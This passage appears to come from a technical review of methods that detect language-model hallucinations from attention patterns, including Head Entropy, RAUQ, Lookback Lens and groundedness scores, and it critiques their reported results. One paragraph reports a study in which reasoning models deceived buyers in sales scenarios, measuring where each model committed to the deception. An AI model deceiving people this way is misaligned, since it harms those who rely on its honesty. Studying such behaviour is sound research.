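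With 40 tokens, the divergence is 0 for an even spread and 3.69 for a row with all its weight on one token. High divergence means low entropy, so the method measures almost the same property as Head Entropy. Van Dijk averages the divergence over the answer's tokens and also trains a sparse logistic regression with one number per head.

The log n term lets the probe use the length of the text as well as the entropies. The term is the same for every head, so the probe's weighted sum contains the average of log n multiplied by the sum of the coefficients. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, longer answers were more often wrong, and answer length alone would rank wrong answers as riskier with an AUROC of 0.64. That is too low to explain the probe's performance, but length could contribute to it.

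Van Dijk tested three models on 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA and HotpotQA, 1,319 math problems from GSM8K, and a few hundred multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. The average AUROC was:

| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

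These are good results for a probe with one number per head, but some of them may be unreliable. On TriviaQA, Llama and Mistral have identical results to three decimals, including accuracy, calibration error and standard deviations, so one row may be a copying error. Qwen's high value on GSM8K might partly reflect unfinished solutions, because the experiment cut off answers at 256 tokens. On TruthfulQA, the predicted probabilities were off by about 0.2 on average, perhaps because the sample was small.

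According to the paper, the signal is strongest in the middle layers. The middle third of the layers contained 53.5% of the heads the probe selected in Llama-3.2-3B and 46.3% in Mistral-7B. In Qwen3-4B, the middle and last thirds tied at 35.9%, barely above the 33.3% expected from an even distribution. Removing the middle layers from the Llama probe lowered its AUROC on TriviaQA only from 0.858 to 0.844, so the other layers carry most of the same information.

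Van Dijk also gives a figure of about 0.5% of all heads, which seems to count only heads that the probe selected on more than one dataset. For Llama-3.2-3B, that would be three or four of 672 heads. But the percentages by layer are consistent with a total of at least 71 selections, or about a tenth of the heads if no head is counted twice. No single head seems essential, because removing the 50 heads with the largest coefficients raised the AUROC on TriviaQA to 0.872. As with SinkProbe, many heads appear to carry overlapping information.

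### Is attention more concentrated in wrong answers?

The argument behind Head Entropy implies that wrong answers should have more widely spread attention. Van Dijk found nearly the opposite when he took the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of the divergence in each answer. Wrong answers tended to have higher values than right ones, especially at the 99th percentile. If the model guesses that the Harlow Street library opened in 1968, the Head Entropy argument predicts that its heads will spread their attention widely, while Van Dijk's finding predicts that some will focus on a single token.

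As with SinkProbe, the accuracy of the two probes can't settle this question, because each head's coefficient can be positive or negative and neither paper publishes the coefficients. Ostmeier and colleagues use Shapley values to estimate how much each head moved a prediction towards "correct" or "incorrect". They find some heads that moved predictions towards "correct" and others that moved them towards "incorrect", and acknowledge that their theory does not fully explain why.

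Shapley values also don't directly show whether high entropy in a given head is a good or bad sign. In a linear model with independent inputs, a head's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its entropy and its average entropy. So a positive value can come from high entropy with a positive coefficient or low entropy with a negative one.

Van Dijk lists how often the probe selected each head, but not whether higher divergence in that head predicted a right or a wrong answer. He also maps the difference in average divergence between right and wrong answers for every head. This map could show the direction, but he discusses only where the differences are largest. His explanation allows for both directions, since attention may spread out when the model lacks knowledge and concentrate on misleading tokens when it is wrongly confident.

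Part of the conflict may come from comparing averages with extremes. Suppose a head has a divergence of 2.5 on all three tokens of a right answer, and divergences of 1.8, 1.8 and 3.6 on those of a wrong one. The wrong answer has the higher maximum but the lower average (2.4). Both probes use averages. When van Dijk replaced the average with the maximum, the AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.858 to 0.795, so extremes seem less informative than typical values.

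Length could also raise the extremes in wrong answers. A head that puts all its weight on the BOS token has a divergence of log n, which rises from 3.69 at the 40th token to 4.09 at the 60th even though the head's behavior hasn't changed. Longer answers also have more tokens at which an extreme value could occur. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features*, reduce the first problem by dividing each row's entropy by its maximum, log n. A row's score then ranges from 0, when all its weight is on one token, to 1, when the weight is spread evenly, whatever its length.

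Van Dijk also reports that extreme divergence occurs mainly at factual words, but the data include too few extreme cases to show that it is more common at named entities, such as people and places, than at other words. Named entities made up 73% of the top 1% of words by divergence, which is only about 11 of 15 words. They also made up 67% of the whole sample (961 of 1,445 words).

### Could the sink explain the conflict?

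A head can look concentrated because it has found the relevant word or because it has put nearly all its weight on the sink. The table shows four possible attention rows over 40 tokens, one of which is the BOS token:

| Weight on BOS | Rest of the weight | Divergence from uniform | 2-Rényi entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | All on "1974" | 3.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | Even over 39 tokens | 3.31 | 0.10 |
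| 0.84 | All on "1974" | 3.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.84 | Even over 39 tokens | 2.66 | 0.35 |

The head in the top row puts half its weight on the date, while the head in the second row adds little to the output if the BOS token has a short value vector. Yet the second head scores as more concentrated on both measures. If guessing causes some heads to attend to the sink, wrong answers could show extreme concentration even though those heads retrieved nothing useful.

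The bottom two rows have the same sink mass, 0.84, the average that Papamichalis and Ruane measured in Llama-3.2-1B. One head concentrates its remaining weight on the date, and the other spreads it across the other tokens. Their divergences differ by 0.59, but their 2-Rényi entropies differ by less than 0.04. The sink's weight almost entirely determines the 2-Rényi entropy because the weights are squared, so in heads with strong sinks, Head Entropy is close to a measure of sink mass.

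The two measures can rank rows in opposite orders. The bottom row is more spread out than the top row by Shannon entropy but more concentrated by 2-Rényi entropy. Ostmeier and colleagues suggest that the two entropies are nearly interchangeable, but they base this on random distributions over 8 to 24 categories, among which rows with one dominant token may have been rare.

The sink could therefore explain why concentration seems to be a good sign in one account and a bad sign in another. Low entropy would mean that some heads were attending to evidence and that others were attending to the sink because no token was relevant. This is only a hypothesis. Binkowski and colleagues describe their sorted sink scores as a measure of attention concentration, but they do not separate the sink from the content tokens either. To test the idea, a researcher could compute sink mass and the entropy of attention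 over the content tokens separately, then compare each measure between right and wrong answers for every head. Recording which token receives the weight in van Dijk's most extreme rows would also help.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) averaged each head's attention entropy at the last token, using a dataset that supplies relevant knowledge with each question. Entropy in the first layer was higher for hallucinated answers, with an AUROC of 0.866–0.941 depending on the model. The study suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the supplied text supports the answer. The result did not hold on datasets without such text.

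That explanation is doubtful for the first layer. Before attention, the vector at each position represents only its own token and perhaps its place in the text, so first-layer attention can match words but can't yet use what a sentence means. The difference might instead come from the wording, length or final token of the hallucinated answers. The result shows that higher entropy can occur with wrong answers when the model is given a passage, but it isn't good evidence that the model searched for support and failed to find it.

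### RAUQ and attention to the previous token

*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, by Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, starts from a more specific pattern, which is that a head's attention to the previous token can drop when the model makes a mistake. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B what King Henry is holding in a portrait of Henry VIII, its answer wrongly included a falcon. One head in layer 29 gave fairly large weight to the previous token in the rest of the answer, but this weight dropped sharply at "falcon". The difference in attention between right and wrong answers was largest for the previous token, smaller for the one before it, and almost zero further back.

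They built this pattern into RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification), which needs no labelled answers. In each layer, RAUQ picks the head with the highest average attention to the previous token over the answer:

selected head = the head h with the largest average of a(h; i, i−1) over i = 2, …, N

Here N is the number of answer tokens. The rule picks heads whose weight can drop a lot, since a weight that averages 0.6 can fall much further than one that averages 0.02. It does not check whether a head behaves differently on wrong answers.

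RAUQ then combines the selected head's weight a(i) with the probability s(i) that the model gave to each token it wrote. The confidence at the first token is s(1), and after that:

c(i) = α × s(i) + (1 − α) × a(i) × c(i−1)

For models without instruction tuning, α is 0.2. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and the head gives the previous token an attention weight of 0.7 each time. The confidences are 0.90, 0.66 and 0.55. If the attention weight from the last token to the one before it drops to 0.2, the last confidence falls to 0.29, although the model gave that token the same probability. Low confidence in an early token also lowers the confidence in later ones.

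Each layer's uncertainty about the answer is the average of −log c(i), and the final score is the highest value among the middle third of the layers. In the example, the drop in attention raises the uncertainty from 0.37 to 0.59. For instruction-tuned models, Vazhentsev and colleagues replace the token probability with a confidence measure based on output entropy and set α to 0.9, which gives attention a much smaller role.

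It is unclear which attention weight RAUQ uses. Vazhentsev and colleagues define it as the weight on the previous token when the model generates the current one. But a model generates token i from the position of token i−1, so this weight could be the previous token's attention to itself. They also describe Sriramanan and colleagues' attention score as using the weights on the previous token, although that score uses each token's attention to itself. Reproducing the method would require checking the code.

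### Does selecting heads help?

Averaging over all the heads in a layer mostly hides the difference between right and wrong answers, so RAUQ depends on selecting suitable ones. To test how much this helps, Vazhentsev and colleagues added parts of RAUQ to Sriramanan and colleagues' attention score and removed parts from RAUQ itself. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio (0 for a random order, 1 for a perfect one), averaged over 12 datasets:

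| Score for Llama-3.1-8B | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| Attention score, all heads, prompt and answer | 0.069 |
| Attention score, all heads, answer only | 0.101 |
| Attention score, selected heads, answer only | 0.144 |
| RAUQ without attention weights | 0.330 |
| RAUQ without the previous token's confidence | 0.388 |
| Full RAUQ | 0.413 |

Selecting heads raised the average ratio from 0.101 to 0.144, but much of the gain came from MMLU, where the ratio rose from 0.232 to 0.414. It rose from 0.020 to 0.154 on one summarisation dataset and fell from 0.117 to −0.043 on another. Attention from the selected heads is still a weak signal by itself. RAUQ without attention does much better, and adding attention weights improves it by 0.083.

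The selected heads also change little between inputs. In layers 12 and 13, RAUQ picked the same head for every input in both a translation dataset and a dataset of conversational questions. Fixing one head per layer, chosen with 100 examples from each dataset, gave an average of 0.394, compared with 0.395 when choosing again for every input. The rule therefore seems to find heads that usually attend to the previous token, and whose weights may vary with the quality of the answer.

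It is less certain that the gain from attention comes from detecting these drops. The formula also gives longer answers higher uncertainty, because each attention weight is below 1 and shrinks the confidence passed on from the previous token. If every token has a probability of 0.9 and every attention weight is 0.5, the uncertainty is 0.11 for a one-token answer but 0.99 for a ten-token answer. The version without attention weights does not do this, so comparing it with full RAUQ mixes the effects of attention and length. Replacing every attention weight with the same constant would separate the two effects.

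Two other experiments add to this doubt. Vazhentsev and colleagues subtracted the average of recent weights from each attention weight, so that only changes in attention would count. On the seven question-answering datasets, this version averaged 0.398, against 0.397 for the original formula, but it did much worse on two of the three summarisation datasets. They also replaced attention with gradient-based importance scores, and the average fell by only 0.4%. They see this as a sign that RAUQ could work without standard attention, but it also makes RAUQ's success weak evidence for anything specific to attention weights.

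RAUQ doesn't resolve the conflict over concentration either. When a head attends less to the previous token, its attention can become more or less concentrated, depending on where the weight goes. Suppose a row has 0.6 on the previous token and 0.4 on the BOS token. If 0.5 moves from the previous token to the BOS token, the Shannon entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.33, but if it spreads over 20 other tokens, the entropy rises. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on general expectations about what comes next when it hallucinates, but they don't report where the lost attention goes.

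When RAUQ rated a wrong answer to a TruthfulQA question as low in uncertainty, the answer was usually a common misconception. The model may have learned these falsehoods in training, and so may repeat them without any sign of uncertainty.

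## Do the signals show that an answer rests on evidence?

There is little direct evidence that the signals show whether an answer is supported. The detectors in the last two sections predict whether an answer is right, not whether it rests on evidence. A few studies label answers by whether a source supports them, and their results range from near chance to moderately good. Experiments that hide parts of the input also show that a model can attend heavily to text that its answer does not depend on.

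### How far can correctness stand in for support?

Even a modest number of lucky guesses and faithful copies of false passages limits what correctness can tell us about support. Suppose 100 answers divide as follows:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 60 | 10 |
| Guessed | 15 | 15 |

A detector that flags all 30 guesses and nothing else detects missing support perfectly, but its AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, because it flags 15 of the 25 wrong answers and 15 of the 75 right ones. No score that depends only on support can do better on these answers. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.85 for correctness, its score must also depend on other information, such as how hard the question is.

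Models can often answer multiple-choice questions correctly without evidence. Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, masked the part of an image that held the evidence for each of 524 questions. Qwen3.5-4B, a model that reads images and text, still answered 37.0% of them correctly.

### A test that separates the two

A researcher can separate support from correctness by changing the evidence while keeping the answer fixed. The model first answers with the evidence passage in its prompt, and the researcher records its attention. The researcher then replaces the passage with an irrelevant one of equal length, feeds the same answer back to the model, and measures how much less probable the answer is.

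Suppose the model gives "1974" a probability of 0.90 with the passage about the library and 0.03 with the irrelevant one. The difference in log probability is 3.4 nats, so the answer depended heavily on the passage. If the probability with the irrelevant passage is instead 0.85, the difference is 0.06 nats, and the model would probably have answered 1974 anyway. Because the answer is 1974 and correct in both cases, a signal that only tracks correctness should be the same in both, but one that detects reliance on the passage should differ.

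In the second case, the model might have read the date from the passage even though it could have answered from memory. Changing the date in the passage helps to settle this, because it shows which source the model follows when the two conflict. Such edits also produce answers that are wrong but supported by the passage, which ordinary datasets rarely contain.

For this test, the attention signal has to come from the original run, because replacing the passage changes the attention rows whether or not the answer depends on the passage. The test also can't distinguish a recalled fact from a guess, since neither does.

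*Look Where It Counts* (Tiwari, Naik and colleagues, 2026) applies part of this idea to images, using probabilities instead of attention. It scores a model's own answer twice, once with an added close-up of a relevant part of the image and once with a close-up of an irrelevant part. The evidence gap is the difference in the answer's average log probability between the two runs. On 115 questions about small details, the gap predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.91–0.98 in three models, compared with 0.85–0.92 for the model's confidence.

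But this gap measures whether the evidence would support the answer, not whether the model used it. If a model guesses that a tiny sign is red and happens to be right, a close-up will make "red" more probable, and the guess will pass as supported. To test whether the model relied on the sign, Tiwari and colleagues would have to remove it from the original image.

### From constraints to the lookback ratio

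Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues looked for signs of support in attention before most of the detectors described so far existed. Their paper, *Attention Satisfies* (2023), treats a factual question as a set of constraints on the answer. In "When did the Harlow Street library open?", the main constraint is the library's name. They found that Llama-2 models tended to attend more to the constraint when they answered correctly. Their detector, SAT Probe, is a logistic regression on the attention that the constraint receives in each layer and head.

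These questions came without a passage, so SAT Probe concerns facts learned in training. Strong attention to the library's name could mean that the model is retrieving facts about the library. It could also mean only that the name is well known, and models tend to answer questions about well-known things more accurately.

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) turned to answers based on a passage in *Lookback Lens*. For each head, they compare attention to the prompt with attention to the text that the model has already written:

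lookback ratio = P / (P + G)

Here P is the average weight per prompt token, and G is the average weight per generated token. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and the model has written five. A head that puts 0.8 of its weight on the prompt and 0.2 on the generated text has P = 0.008 and G = 0.04, so its ratio is 0.17. If the split changes to 0.95 and 0.05, the ratio rises to 0.49. A logistic regression uses the ratios of all heads, averaged over a stretch of text, to estimate whether that stretch is faithful to the passage.

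A head can have a high ratio without attending to the evidence. If the BOS token counts as part of the prompt, the ratio is the same whether the head puts all of the 0.8 on that token or on "1974". With the same split of 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio also rises with the length of the answer, from 0.17 after five generated tokens to 0.67 after 50.

In 2026, Binkowski and colleagues, in their tests of SinkProbe, and Ostmeier and colleagues re-evaluated Lookback Lens as a baseline for predicting correctness. Ostmeier and colleagues found that it did well even for Qwen3-32B, which received every question without a passage. Without a passage, the Lookback Lens ratio compares attention to the question with attention to the answer so far, so its success cannot show that the model relied on a source. Scores for predicting faithfulness may be lower, as Matys and colleagues' results for the sum of attention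 to a passage suggest.

TOHA, introduced in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* by Bazarova, Yugay and colleagues (2025), uses a graph instead of the ratio. It treats each token as a point and sets the distance between two tokens to 1 minus the attention weight between them. For each head, TOHA finds the shortest set of links that connects every answer token to the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens.

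Suppose an answer has two tokens, and each link's length is one minus its attention weight. The first answer token gives a weight of 0.6 to a prompt token, and the second gives 0.7 to the first answer token, so the links have lengths of 0.4 and 0.3, for a total of 0.7. If the first token's strongest link to the prompt weakens to a weight of 0.1, and the second token gives 0.2 to a prompt token, the shortest total that connects both answer tokens to the prompt is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. In certain heads, identified using a small labelled sample, a high total suggests that the answer is only loosely tied to the prompt. But a link to a BOS token in the prompt would shorten the total just as much as an equally strong link to the evidence.

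### Errors against the input and errors of knowledge

In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) tested whether the best detector depends on the type of error. They call an error intrinsic if the output contradicts the input or adds details that the input lacks, and extrinsic if it comes from a gap in what the model learned.

Their intrinsic tests come closer to measuring support than most. In one, the passages contradict real-world facts and the model has to follow the passage, so a true answer that ignores the passage counts as wrong. In the others, the passage contradicts itself or doesn't contain the answer. The extrinsic tests use questions drawn from Wikipedia and questions about things that don't exist.

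Hajji and colleagues modified RAUQ, which combines token probabilities with one head's attention to the previous token in each layer. They replaced that head with either the mean over all heads in the layer or attention rollout, which multiplies the averaged attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much one token can affect another through the tokens in between. They also replaced attention to the previous token with the average attention weight on all input tokens or on all earlier tokens.

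Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, detected extrinsic errors best. It did poorly on intrinsic errors, where the variants that average attention over the input or over all earlier tokens did best. A model that misreads a passage may misread it the same way each time, leaving little variation for semantic entropy to measure.

The table compares the ways to combine heads, using attention to the previous token, with two methods that use no attention. It gives the AUROC for one intrinsic test, in which passages contradict themselves, and for all datasets pooled:

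| Method | Contradictory passages, Qwen2.5-7B | Pooled, Qwen2.5-7B | Pooled, Llama-3.1-8B | Pooled, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ, one selected head per layer | 0.709 | 0.784 | 0.794 | 0.768 |
| RAUQ, mean over heads | 0.696 | 0.791 | 0.801 | 0.762 |
| RAUQ, rollout | 0.685 | 0.792 | 0.801 | 0.764 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.469 | 0.772 | 0.771 | 0.746 |
| Perplexity | 0.504 | 0.784 | 0.758 | 0.676 |

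In five of six models, averaging the heads beat selecting one on the pooled data, but only by 0.004–0.007. On the contradictory passages, selecting one head worked slightly better. Whether the method uses RAUQ's formula seems to matter much more here than how it combines heads.

The best result on the contradictory passages, 0.722, came from averaging a selected head's attention over the input. This score may not show that low attention to the input reveals an unsupported answer, because the averaged attention can barely change the confidence. Attention weights sum to one, so their average over 300 input tokens can't exceed 0.0033. With RAUQ's mixing parameter α at 0.5 and a token probability of 0.9, the confidence must lie between 0.450 and 0.452, wherever the head attends. The variant that averages over all earlier tokens also scored 0.722, and Hajji and colleagues attribute the match to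 low attention values.

Because attention has so little influence on the score, the score is close to perplexity plus RAUQ's penalty for longer answers. If the variant treats the first token as RAUQ does and α is 0.5, the penalty is zero for a one-token answer and 0.62 for a ten-token answer. Answer length could then explain much of the gap between 0.722 and perplexity's 0.504. A baseline that used only answer length would show how much of the gap it explains.

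Two other choices may inflate the results. Hajji and colleagues chose α to maximize AUROC on the same benchmarks, which gave the RAUQ variants an advantage over methods without such tuning. When datasets are pooled, a score can also do well by telling the datasets apart. In Mistral-7B, RAUQ scores with averaged heads were high for questions about nonexistent things and low for questions that the passage answers, but they separated answerable from unanswerable questions less clearly within a single dataset.

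### Groundedness scores for clinical summaries

In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) scored each sentence in medical summaries by how strongly it attends to a source sentence. The summaries covered doctor-patient conversations and the findings of chest X-ray reports.

For each generated token, the method averages the attention weights over every layer and head. It then adds up the averaged weights within each source sentence and uses the largest sum as the token's score. If one source sentence's sum is 0.03 and the others are 0.01 or less, the token's score is 0.03. A summary sentence's groundedness score combines its tokens' scores, for example by taking their mean or maximum.

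Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged whether the source supported each summary sentence. About 38% of the sentences from each model lacked full support. Yan and colleagues compared the groundedness score with a simple baseline, the greatest similarity in meaning between the summary sentence and any source sentence:

| Model | Groundedness AUROC | Similarity AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, trained further on medical data | 0.767 | 0.764 |
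| Qwen3-8B, general-purpose | 0.586 | 0.697 |

Withholding the lowest-scoring fifth of HuatuoGPT's sentences raised the share of faithful sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%. A perfect ranking would have raised it to 77.1%, so this is a useful gain for a score that takes almost no extra computation once the summary is generated.

For Qwen3-8B, the score was 0.586, not much better than chance. Even that is probably optimistic, because Yan and colleagues picked the best of six ways to combine token scores for each model. For Qwen3-8B, they used the maximum. The mean gave 0.518, and the other four methods gave scores below 0.5. Withholding a moderate share of the output raised the faithful share from 62.2% to 64–65%, but withholding more than 80% lowered it.

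Qwen3-8B's attention still identified the relevant source sentences well. When Yan and colleagues used the same averaged weights to cite sources, the citations matched the judge's with an F1 score (a measure that balances missed and wrong citations) of 92 out of 100 on X-ray reports and 88 on conversations. So attention can point to the right sentence without showing whether the model reported it correctly. If a report says "no sign of fracture", we would expect strong attention to that sentence whether the summary says "fracture" or "no fracture".

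Averaging over all heads may also weaken the signal. Qwen3-8B's mean groundedness score was 0.023 for sentences with correct citations and 0.020 for the rest, so the top source sentence received only about 2% of the attention. Small changes in the sink can then change the scores substantially. If the sink's share falls from 0.84 to 0.82 and everything else keeps its proportions, every score rises by an eighth, even though the model attends to the same sentence as before.

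Yan and colleagues suggest that medical training gave HuatuoGPT more informative attention patterns. That is possible, but HuatuoGPT builds on Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier model than Qwen3-8B, so other differences between the models could also explain the result. Comparing HuatuoGPT with Qwen2.5-VL would be a better test.

### Does attention match what the answer depends on?

In *Learning What Matters*, Allchin (2026) compared attention with the text that answers depend on. He built contexts from short records, such as a name and its code, so he knew which record held the answer. He masked records at every layer, which stopped the rest of the text from attending to them without changing any positions. A record is necessary if masking it changes the answer. A set of records is sufficient if the model still answers correctly from that set alone.

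When only one record was relevant, the record that received the most attention was almost always the one the answer depended on. In small models that Allchin trained for this test, masking the relevant record changed 98% of correct answers, and masking another record chosen at random changed none. The relevant record received the most attention from the answer position in 99% of cases.

Attention weights and masking tests agreed less when the context included outdated records. Allchin gave existing language models 16 records, in which later sentences updated the value for a name, and asked for the current value. On questions that Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-9B answered correctly, masking the current record changed every answer, while masking a random record changed at most 1% of answers. Yet an outdated record received more attention than the current one in 58%, 43% and 72% of cases,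 respectively. The models seem to attend to every record that matches the name and select the current one through some other part of their computation.

The attention sink explains only part of this mismatch. In both Qwen models, the first record received the most attention from the answer position in all 2,000 examples that Allchin used for training, regardless of its content. When he placed an unrelated sentence before it, that record received the most attention in only 33–51% of examples. When he excluded questions in which an outdated record came first, the mismatch fell to 48%, 29% and 65%.

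Allchin also measured how much the sink matters in practice. He trained small networks to pick two records, and let the language model answer from those two alone. One network learned to imitate the model's attention, and the other learned from the record that the answer depends on. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after he removed the first record from the imitation target and barred it from selection:

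| Model | Task and number of records | Attention, sink kept | Attention, sink removed | Dependence, sink removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | One relevant record, 16 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | One relevant record, 32 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outdated records, 16 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outdated records, 32 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | One relevant record, 16 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
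| Qwen2.5-7B | One relevant record, 32 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outdated records, 16 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outdated records, 32 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

With the sink in place, imitating attention wasted one of the two choices on the first record. Removing the sink closed the whole gap on the task with outdated records, probably because two choices leave room for both a current and an outdated record. It closed only part of the gap on the other task. These results strongly support excluding the sink from measures of attention to evidence, and give some evidence that excluding it is not enough.

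Averaging over heads also hides evidence. In another task, one record pointed to a second record that held the answer, so the model usually needed both. Attention pooled over all heads ranked these two records highest in only 1–6% of the questions that the two Qwen models and Yi answered correctly. The best single head, which Allchin chose using separate examples, did so in 39–71%. A probe with a separate coefficient for each head could in principle find such a head, but the clinical groundedness score cannot, because it averages all heads.

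Masking can also mislead. If two records both state the answer, masking only one leaves the answer unchanged, even though it depends on the pair. If only one value is left unmasked, the model may copy it without connecting it to the question, which makes that record appear sufficient. The separating test on a passage about the library would therefore have to change every mention of 1974 at once and keep other dates that the model could give instead.

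The method also seems to work on ordinary text. Allchin took 16-sentence passages from SQuAD and replaced the answers with false ones so that the models couldn't rely on memory. Masking one sentence at a time identified the annotated evidence sentence in 92% of examples. Allchin used such labels to decide which parts of a long text a model should keep. They could also show whether SinkProbe or a lookback probe scores an answer differently when the answer depends on the passage.

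### When the evidence is in a marked part of an image

Questions about images allow a further check because researchers can draw a box around the evidence. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was 37.0% when they masked the box and 59.2% when they masked an equally large area elsewhere, so the box did contain evidence. They then used separate questions to rank 128 heads in Qwen3.5-4B by how strongly each attended to such boxes. Disabling the top four lowered accuracy to 60.3% on the full set of 1,396 questions, while disabling four random heads in the same layers left it at 73.5%, which shows that the top four helped the model find the evidence.

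Even so, attention predicted correctness only moderately well. On V\*, a set of questions about small details, they measured at the end of each question what share of the four heads' image attention fell inside the box, leaving out the text and any sink in it. The share was higher than if attention were spread evenly over the image for 80% of correct answers, but also for 55% of wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.66, with a wide confidence interval (0.54–0.77) because the model gave only 29 wrong answers. Apparently, a model can attend to the evidence and still misread it.

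The result also depends on where in the output attention is measured. Qwen3.5-4B writes out its reasoning before it answers. For a set of training questions, Wang and colleagues compared its attention to an object with its attention to an equally large area of background, using a score where 0.5 means no preference. The score at words that stated facts about the object was 0.77 in the first half of the reasoning and 0.72 in the second. It was 0.50 at the final answer token. A detector that measured attention only at that token would miss the evidence that the model had used earlier.

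Low attention to the image isn't always a warning sign, either. Raghu and Pandev (2026), in *Don't Blink*, drew boxes around the evidence for 900 questions and tested three models that also write out their reasoning. Attention to the boxes fell by 53–91% on average between the start of the reasoning and the end of the answer. On MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-level science questions, confident answers with little attention to the image were especially likely to be wrong in two of the three models. This wasn't the case on MathVista, which has maths problems with diagrams.

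Raghu and Pandev also tried rejecting the answers for which the model paid the least attention to the image, while keeping the number of rejected answers the same. The error rate among the remaining answers fell by 0.7–1.9 percentage points for two models on MMMU-Pro and rose by 1.2–1.9 points for all three on MathVista. Raghu and Pandev suggest that a model can often read what it needs from a diagram early and do the rest symbolically. Its final answer would then rest on the image even though its attention had moved elsewhere.

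## When does a model commit to an answer, and what do the heads show then?

A language model can settle on an answer well before writing it, so an attention measurement depends on where in the text a researcher takes it. Few studies measure attention near the moment of decision, and those that do have not compared guesses with supported answers. They show that signals can differ greatly between positions, and that measuring attention only at the final answer can miss evidence the model used earlier.

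### Three commitment points

"Commitment" can refer to a token, a layer or a sentence, and each has its own test:

| Commitment point | Test |
|---|---|
| The token that states the answer | Find the first token in the answer that rules out the alternatives. |
| The layer at which that token becomes the favourite | Turn the vector after each layer into next-token probabilities, and find the layer from which the token stays ahead. |
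| The sentence of reasoning after which the answer no longer changes | Cut the text after each sentence, let the model finish it many times, and count how often it reaches the same answer. |

Suppose a passage says that builders finished the Harlow Street library in 1968 and that it opened in 1974. A model with 32 layers reasons for three sentences before it says when the library opened. A researcher samples 50 continuations from each point in the text:

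| Text so far | Continuations that answer 1974 |
|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 28 of 50 |
| "The passage gives two dates." | 27 of 50 |
| "One is when the builders finished." | 30 of 50 |
| "The question is about the opening, so the other date applies." | 48 of 50 |
| "It opened in" | 50 of 50 |

If we say the model commits once at least 90% of continuations agree from then on, it commits at the third sentence of its reasoning. The token that states the answer comes later, after "It opened in". If the model splits years into "19" and "74", the token that decides between the two dates is "74", because both start with "19".

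To find the layer, the researcher looks at the position of "in", from which the model predicts the first token of the date. Assume for simplicity that each year is one token. A technique called the logit lens applies the model's final output step to the vector after each layer ℓ, which gives a margin between the two candidates:

margin(ℓ) = log p(ℓ, 1974) − log p(ℓ, 1968)

If the margin is negative up to layer 17 and positive from layer 18 onwards, the layer of commitment is 18. The model could still have settled on the answer in the previous sentence of the text, because it runs through all 32 layers again for every token and has to recompute its preference at each position from the text so far.

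In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) used the resampling test to study deception. They put four reasoning models in five situations where deceiving someone is advantageous, such as selling a car with hidden defects, and sampled 50 continuations from each chosen point in the reasoning. A sentence counted as a commitment point if it raised the share of deceptive continuations by more than 0.3. With 50 samples per point, the standard error of such a difference is at most 0.1, so chance would rarely produce a jump of that size between two given points.

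Depending on the model, only 16–58% of the deceptive texts contained a jump. On average, the jump came 57–67% of the way through the reasoning. In the other texts, the model may have committed gradually or leaned towards deception from the start. Some answers therefore have no single sentence where a researcher could look for a change in attention.

A model can also keep reasoning long after its answer has become stable. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes a sharp shift from an uncertain phase to a phase with stable, highly accurate answers, after which models keep generating unnecessary text. In such cases, attention at the final answer may show how the model restates its conclusion rather than how it reached it.

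### Why averaging can hide the decision

Most detectors average over many tokens, although only a few tokens may involve a real choice. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, tested how much a token's position matters for signals from the model's output probabilities. They analysed responses from three Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B in RAGTruth, a dataset in which annotators marked the hallucinated stretches.

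Output entropy and perplexity separated the first token of a hallucinated stretch from non-hallucinated tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens in the same stretch, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. This may be because the first wrong token makes the next ones easy to predict. For example, if a model writes the first name of a real person who is the wrong answer, it may then give that person's surname with high confidence.

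The median hallucinated stretch was six to eight tokens long, depending on the model. If a signal has an AUROC of 0.80 at the first of seven tokens and carries no information at the other six, averaging it over all seven lowers the AUROC to about 0.62. This assumes that the noise is normally distributed, independent between tokens and equally large at each one.

The contrast between first and later tokens may partly reflect the kind of word at each position. Hallucinated stretches often start with a name, number or other factual detail, where many continuations are possible even when the model is right. A fairer test would compare the first tokens of these stretches with the first tokens of correct names and numbers. The signal at the first token also varied a lot between responses, so a threshold that works for one response may fail for another.

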